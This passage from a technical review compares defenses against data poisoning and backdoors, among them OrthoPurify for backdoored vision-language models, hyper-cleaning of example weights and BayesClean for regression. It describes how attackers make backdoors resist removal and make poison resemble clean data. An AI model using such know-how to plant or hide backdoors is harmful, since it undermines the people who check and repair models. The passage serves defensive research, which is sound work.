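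The copies without a planted backdoor may still contain one, because light fine-tuning on clean text may not remove a backdoor that the suspect model already had. A detector that correctly finds this original backdoor would appear to be raising false alarms, and tuning would avoid the settings that work. According to the second study, the procedure does not depend on whether the original model was poisoned, and the good detection rates suggest that the problem was not severe in these tests. It still deserves a direct test, with the settings tuned separately on clean and poisoned originals.

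A defender could tune λ in a similar way by adding mislabeled examples with a known trigger to the training data and measuring the result on trusted examples with that trigger. This would require training on the full dataset for every λ instead of light fine-tuning, and the planted attack would have to be about as strong as the real one. In the example with 100 clean points, a penalty weight of about 1 stops one poisoned point from flipping the output, but ten poisoned points require 12.5, so a defender who planted too few would choose too small a weight.

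### OrthoPurify's use of clean performance

A defender worried about backdoors could also still monitor only clean performance, but choose the strongest treatment that leaves it about the same rather than the setting that makes it best. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for OrthoPurify, a method for repairing models that describe images or answer questions about them.

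OrthoPurify subtracts the public weights that existed before fine-tuning from the suspect weights to get the suspect update. It then fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and subtracts the original public weights to get a clean update. From each update matrix, it extracts the k directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. Most directions in a backdoored update lie within 30° of those in a clean one, while a few lie more than 70° away. The method removes the suspect update's directions that lie beyond a chosen angle from the clean ones, in one step and without retraining.

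With the default settings of k = 10 and an angle of 50°, attack success rates fell from 82–100% to zero in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Clean performance usually changed little or improved. The largest drop was on a question-answering task, from 70.2 to 61.4.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with k = 10 and reducing it only if clean performance drops noticeably, because a larger k lets the method inspect more of the update. If the defender suspects that an attacker has prepared for OrthoPurify, they advise lowering the angle as far as clean performance allows, since a lower angle removes more directions. Neither choice requires triggered examples.

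In the example with 1,000 clean points, this rule would also have found the heavy penalty, which removed most of the backdoor while giving up 2% of the clean output. It would have worked less well with the gradient penalty. After 90 epochs, a defender willing to lose two points of accuracy relative to the weakest penalty would have stopped at the middle one, and the attack would still have succeeded 72% of the time. With ordinary weight decay, the strongest setting might not be the safest if Granziol and Flynn's result holds for the defender's model.

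How much loss the defender tolerates can decide the outcome for OrthoPurify too. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains the backdoor to stay close to the directions of clean fine-tuning. These are the results at one strength of that constraint, with clean performance measured by CIDEr, a score for how well captions match human ones:

| Angle | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|
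| No defense | 93.8% | 123.3 |
| 50° | 91.4% | 122.8 |
| 30° | 10.9% | 124.1 |
| 20° | 0% | 117.1 |

Performance at 20° is 5% lower than that of the undefended model, though the researchers consider the two comparable. When they tuned a rival method that prunes neurons, they allowed a drop of 2.5%. A defender who applied that limit here would stop at 30°, where about one in nine attacks still works. The defender can't tell from the clean scores whether the drop at 20° is harmless or necessary.

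The precaution can also worsen a model that has no backdoor. The default settings lowered one clean question-answering model's score from 71.0 to 66.9, although three other clean models improved slightly.

OrthoPurify assumes that the backdoor occupies a few directions that clean fine-tuning does not use, and that the defender has trustworthy weights from before the attack. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in the experiments with 250 documents, the public weights would already contain the backdoor. The backdoor would then be missing from the difference that OrthoPurify examines, so the method would have nothing to remove. The planted-copy detectors do not need earlier weights, but the defender must specify what kind of behavior to search for, such as a fixed answer or an overlong summary. All of these methods are also vulnerable if someone has contaminated the clean examples.

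## Using the trusted set to weight or remove training examples

A defender who learns a penalty uses the trusted set to choose a single number. The defender could instead use it to decide how much each training example should count, or which ones to delete. This can repair damage that no penalty can, but the defender then has to choose thousands of numbers using the same few trusted examples.

### Data hyper-cleaning

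Data hyper-cleaning gives each training example i its own weight aᵢ, usually between 0 and 1, and treats these weights as hyperparameters. The defender's problem is to

minimize over a₁, …, aₙ the trusted loss L(w*; T),

where w* minimizes Σ aᵢℓᵢ(w) over w, and ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i. An example with a weight of 1 counts fully, and one with a weight of 0 has no effect on the model.

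The hypergradient follows by the same steps as for λ. The derivative of the trusted loss with respect to aᵢ is

−∇L(w*; T)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*),

where H is now the Hessian of the weighted training loss. Giving example i a little more weight moves the model in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. If that move raises the trusted loss, the derivative is positive, and gradient descent lowers aᵢ.

In the five-point example, suppose that every point starts with a weight of 1 and that there is no penalty.

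| Poisoned point | Derivative for each clean point | Derivative for the poisoned point | w with the best penalty | w with the best example weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −6) | −0.39 | 1.57 | close to 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 1 |

In all three cases, gradient descent lowers the weight of the poisoned point, whichever direction that point moves w. Once the weight reaches zero, the model has the correct w of 1. A penalty can only shrink w, so it fully repairs only the first attack.

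### The original experiment

Franceschi and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 on 20,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They used 5,000 for training, 5,000 as the trusted set and 10,000 for testing, and corrupted the labels of 2,500 training images. The model was softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. They capped the sum of the example weights at a number R to push the weights of bad examples to exactly zero.

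After learning the weights, they deleted every training image with a weight of zero and trained a final model on the remaining images plus the trusted ones. Adding the trusted images is reasonable because no hyperparameters are left to choose, but the defender then needs other clean data to test the final model.

| Data for the final model | Test accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images, 2,500 of them mislabeled | 87.74% | – |
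| Images left after hyper-cleaning, plus the trusted set | 90.00–90.09% | 0.914–0.924 |
| The 7,500 correctly labeled images | 90.46% | 1 |

The F1 score combines the share of deleted images that were mislabeled with the share of mislabeled images that the method deleted. If both shares were 92%, the score would be 0.92. The ranges cover four values of R from 1,000 to 2,500, so the choice of R made little difference.

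Hyper-cleaning recovered about 85% of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. At first it discarded mostly mislabeled images. Later it also discarded some correctly labeled ones, yet test accuracy kept improving.

The experiment used as many trusted images as suspect ones, a setup that Franceschi and colleagues say "does not necessarily reflect a realistic scenario". They also didn't report the accuracy of a model trained only on the 5,000 trusted images. It might have been nearly 90%, since training on 7,500 correctly labeled images gave 90.46%. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find wrong labels, but not that cleaning the suspect data is much better than leaving them out.

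### Only 100 trusted images

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, made the task harder. They kept the training set at 5,000 digits but used only 100 trusted ones, and changed 40%, 60% or 80% of the training labels to a random wrong digit. They compared their method for learning example weights with four earlier ones. The table gives the results for a linear model.

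| Mislabeled | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy, earlier methods | F1 score, new method | F1 score from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82.9% | 55.6–73.9% | 72.1% | 60% |
| 60% | 79.5% | 51.2–64.6% | 55.2% | 40% |
| 80% | 69.5% | 46.8–61.2% | 35.2% | 20% |

With a small neural network, the new method reached 85.3%, 80.7% and 70.3%.

Masiha and colleagues rank the images by weight and mark the top ones as correctly labeled, choosing as many as there are correct labels. Their F1 score therefore equals the share of chosen images whose labels are correct, which differs from the meaning of F1 in the 2017 experiment. The last column is not from their paper but follows from this definition. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a random choice would score 60%.

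By that standard, the learned weights separate good labels from bad ones only moderately well. Three of the four earlier methods scored below 60% at the lowest noise level. One of them scored 36.5%, close to the worst possible score of 33%. Reversing that method's judgments would make it useful, so there may have been a problem with its settings or with the scoring. The new method's large lead over the others is therefore weak evidence of how well hyper-cleaning works in general.

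Masiha and colleagues attribute their method's better results to a difference in how it chooses among sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. A neural network can have many such sets, and their method searches among them for one with a low trusted loss. This may explain the results for the network, but it cannot explain those for the linear model, because their training loss includes an L2 penalty, which leaves a linear model with only one minimum.

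The comparison also lacks two simple baselines. One is a model trained on the 100 trusted digits alone, which might match the 70% that the best method reached at the highest noise level. The other is a model trained on all 5,000 images with equal weights and a well-chosen penalty, which could do fairly well because the random errors are spread over nine wrong digits.

### A language model with blank answers

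In *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Liu and Luo (2025) applied hyper-cleaning to GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They used Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They kept 20% of it clean as the trusted set and used the other 80% for training, after replacing the answers in 50%, 90% or 99% of those examples with empty strings.

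One method learned a weight for each of 10,000 data sources instead of each example, and required the weights to add up to 1. It moved weight away from the blank answers faster than two earlier methods did at all three levels of corruption.

The paper reports how much weight remained on the corrupted data, but not whether the model wrote better answers. At 99% corruption, only about 400 training examples were intact, compared with more than 10,000 trusted ones, so a developer in that situation should simply train on the trusted examples. A one-line search for blank answers would also have found all the corruption. The experiment is best read as a test of how quickly example weights can be learned for a language model.

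None of these three experiments involved an attacker, and the corruption was random or uniform. In the 2015 PDF study, random label flips did far less harm than points an attacker carefully placed, so success at finding random errors doesn't show that example weights would withstand poison designed to defeat them.

### One penalty or thousands of weights

If the training loss includes a fixed penalty, halving every example weight aᵢ has the same effect on the model as doubling the penalty weight. Example weights can therefore do everything that raising the penalty can, so the best example weights never give a higher trusted loss than the best penalty at or above the fixed one. A lower trusted loss helps only if it carries over to new inputs.

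A small example shows how it may not. Suppose four training points all have x = 1, with labels 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the correct w is 1. The labels are noisy but not poisoned. The trusted set has a single point at (1, 2), which happens to have a high label.

Training on all four points without a penalty gives the correct w of 1. A penalty would shrink w and raise the trusted loss, so a defender who tunes the penalty sets it to zero and keeps the correct model. A defender who learns example weights instead deletes the two points labeled 0, which lowers the trusted loss to zero but raises w to 2, twice the correct value.

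Such errors can also affect the penalty. If the trusted label were 0, both defenders would end up with w close to 0. But a penalty can fit errors in the trusted set only by shrinking the model, while example weights can produce any w from 0 to 2.

The risk of overfitting the trusted set grows with the number of hyperparameters per trusted example. The 2023 study of learned penalties chose one λ with 500 or 1,000 trusted images. Franceschi and colleagues learned one weight per trusted image, and Masiha and colleagues learned 50 per image. Bao and colleagues learned ten weights per validation image in the experiment where the test loss rose as the validation loss fell.

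Penalties can carry the same risk if there are enough of them. In another experiment, Liu and Luo learned 101,631 L2 penalties, one for each input feature, for a model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. They had about 18,000 posts in total.

Giving one weight to each data source is a sensible compromise. A company with 20 data suppliers would have 20 weights to learn, and a few hundred trusted examples could plausibly be enough to learn them. But removing a supplier also removes its good examples, and this method would not stop an attacker who had poisoned a little of every supplier's data.

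Neither approach helps against a backdoor that leaves the trusted loss unchanged. In the trigger version of the five-point example, the unpenalized model fits every trusted point exactly, so the slope of the trusted loss is zero. The derivative for every training example is therefore also zero, and the poisoned example keeps its full weight.

### The computing cost

A grid search is impossible with 5,000 example weights, so hyper-cleaning requires gradients.

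With reverse mode, computing each gradient does not take much more computation than it would for a single λ. Franceschi and colleagues confirmed this on a network with 199,210 weights, where the time per update stayed about the same as they added example weights. However, the updates have to run one after another, and each needs its own training run.

Liu and Luo use a newer approach that avoids both reverse mode's stored training steps and the second derivatives. It trains two copies of the model:

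1. Train the first copy on the weighted training loss.
2. Train the second copy on c times the weighted training loss plus the trusted loss, where c is a large number. Liu and Luo used 1,000 for GPT-2.
3. For each example, subtract the first copy's loss from the second copy's loss and multiply the difference by c. The result approximates the derivative with respect to aᵢ.

The trusted loss pulls the second copy slightly toward the trusted data. If this shift makes the model fit a training example worse, that example conflicts with the trusted data and should get less weight. In the five-point example under the (1, 6) attack, c = 100 gives 0.799 for the poisoned point and −0.199 for each clean one, close to the exact values of 0.8 and −0.2.

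Liu and Luo left out methods that need second derivatives because such methods are difficult to run on several GPUs. Their theory assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is not true of GPT-2, so it doesn't guarantee their GPT-2 result.

Gradient methods also have settings to choose. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition*, point out that existing methods for non-convex problems base their step sizes on properties of the loss that are often unknown or take a lot of computation to estimate. In practice, people try several values. For the newsgroup experiment, Liu and Luo considered nine step sizes and, for three of the five methods, four values of c. Shi and colleagues propose a method that finds its step sizes as it runs. Without such a method, a defender who learns example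 weights may still need a grid search to get the gradient method working.

### Trusted items in regression

In regression, defenses often delete suspicious training points. Debugging Using Trusted Items (DUTI; Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) selects these points by looking for those that most influence the model's error on a small trusted set.

DUTI searches for small changes to the training labels that would make the trained model predict the trusted items well, then flags the points whose labels it changed most. This is also a bilevel problem with one adjustable number per training point, but it produces a list of suspect points that a person can check, whereas hyper-cleaning changes the training data directly.

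*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) compared DUTI with several defenses that use no trusted data. Unlike the hyper-cleaning experiments, these included an attacker, who constrained the poison to resemble clean data to varying degrees. The attacker did not know which defense was in use. Poison made up as much as 45% of the training set. The table lists the four datasets for linear regression.

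| Dataset | Training points | Features | Trusted items for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

They measured each defense by its gain, the percentage by which it reduced test error compared with an undefended model. If a defense lowers the error from 0.2 to 0.1, the gain is 50%. If it raises the error from 0.2 to 0.3, the gain is −50%, meaning the defense made the model worse.

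DUTI performed well on three datasets and poorly on Boston house prices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not explain the exception, but an obvious possibility is that the trusted set was too small. Its eight items cannot determine 13 feature weights even without noise, so many different changes to the training data would fit those items equally well.

Several defenses that don't use trusted data sometimes did worse than no defense. TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors. Proda does something similar, starting from many small random groups of points, and SEVER removes points whose gradients are unusual. All three did well with little poison and worse with a lot. In the study's first round of tests, most defenses did worse than no defense when the poison most closely resembled clean data.

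Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think these methods fail because a large amount of poison makes the model fit the poisoned points. The clean points can then have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so a defense that removes the points with the largest errors removes clean points. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at about 24% poison, even though it was given their exact number. A trusted set avoids this problem because it contains no poisoned points, however many the attacker adds to the training data.

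The settings also put some defenses at a disadvantage. DUTI, TRIM, SEVER and Proda require the fraction of points to reject as an input, which the researchers set at 40% throughout. These defenses must therefore discard at least a third of the clean data when 10% of the training set is poisoned, and keep some of the poison when 45% is. The setting is harsh but not unrealistic, since a defender who does not know the poisoning fraction faces the same difficulty.

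### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defense that needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the poisoning fraction. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a range of plausible values for each label, and rejects points whose labels fall outside that range.

The model assumes that each label equals w·x plus random noise with variance s², and that before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t². The mean of the weights given the data is then the ridge regression solution with penalty strength s²/t². The penalty is heavier when the labels are noisier or the weights are expected to be smaller.

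BayesClean works in three steps:

1. Choose s² and t² to make the observed training labels as probable as possible, with the poison included. This sets both the noise level and the penalty.
2. For each training point, compute the predicted label and its standard deviation σ. This spread includes both the noise and the uncertainty about the weights.
3. Accept points within 0.5σ of the prediction, flag those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and reject the rest. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged points too.

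(The third step follows the paper's description of an interval around the prediction. Its printed formula compares absolute values instead, and would also accept a label far below a positive prediction.)

Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the training errors, which raises the estimated noise and widens the range. The cutoff therefore changes with the attack, while 0.5 and 1.5 stay the same for every dataset and amount of poison.

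The five-point example shows when this works. Under the (1, 6) attack, BayesClean learns a penalty weight of 5/3, which gives w = 1.5 and σ = 2.4. The clean labels are 0.5 from the prediction, within the limit of 1.2, while the poisoned label is 4.5 away, beyond the limit of 3.6. Rejecting the poisoned label and retraining gives the correct w of 1. The (1, −6) attack fails in the same way.

Under the (1, −1) attack, BayesClean learns a penalty weight of 4, with w = 1/3 and σ = 0.94. The clean labels are 0.67 from the model's prediction and the poisoned label is 1.33 from it. Both distances are between 0.47 and 1.41, so the method flags all five points and cannot distinguish the poisoned one. One trusted point at (1, 1) would be enough for example weighting to identify it. Five points are too few for a fair test of BayesClean, but a poisoned label this close to the clean ones would be hard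 for any method to detect without trusted data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation selected the same penalty weights, 5/3 and 4, for these two attacks. Both procedures learn from the poisoned data and select a poor penalty. BayesClean can still succeed because it uses the penalized model to find suspicious points, and removing those points matters more than the penalty.

On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defenses when there was little poison and the attacker made no effort to hide it. It did better than most of them once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, even when the poison resembled clean data. It was also competitive in most cases when used to filter the training data for small neural networks on the loan and heart disease datasets, though the networks were harder to protect with any of the defenses.

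Part of BayesClean's advantage may come from rejecting more points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only 38% of them are within half a standard deviation of zero, so a defender who rejects the flagged points would lose about 62% of the data even when there is no attack. The other defenses kept 60% of the points at every level of poison, so they could not reject as many when much of the data was poisoned. Linear regression with thousands of points and a few dozen features can still work after losing that much data, but larger models might not. The attacker did not know about BayesClean, so the results do not show how well it would work against poison designed to stay within the range it accepts.

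### The missing comparison

The 2026 study did not include a penalty learned from trusted data among its defenses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues first chose the penalty for their regression models by cross-validation on clean data, but its value was so low that it had almost no effect, so they used no penalty in later experiments. BayesClean learns a penalty, but from the poisoned training data.

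The study therefore cannot show whether trusted items are more useful in DUTI or for choosing λ, and the hyper-cleaning experiments don't compare example weights with a learned penalty either. It would be easy to add this comparison to the regression study by fitting ridge regression to each poisoned dataset with 20 different penalties and keeping the one with the lowest error on the trusted items DUTI used. Boston house prices would be the most interesting case, because eight trusted items might be enough to choose one λ even though they were too few for DUTI.
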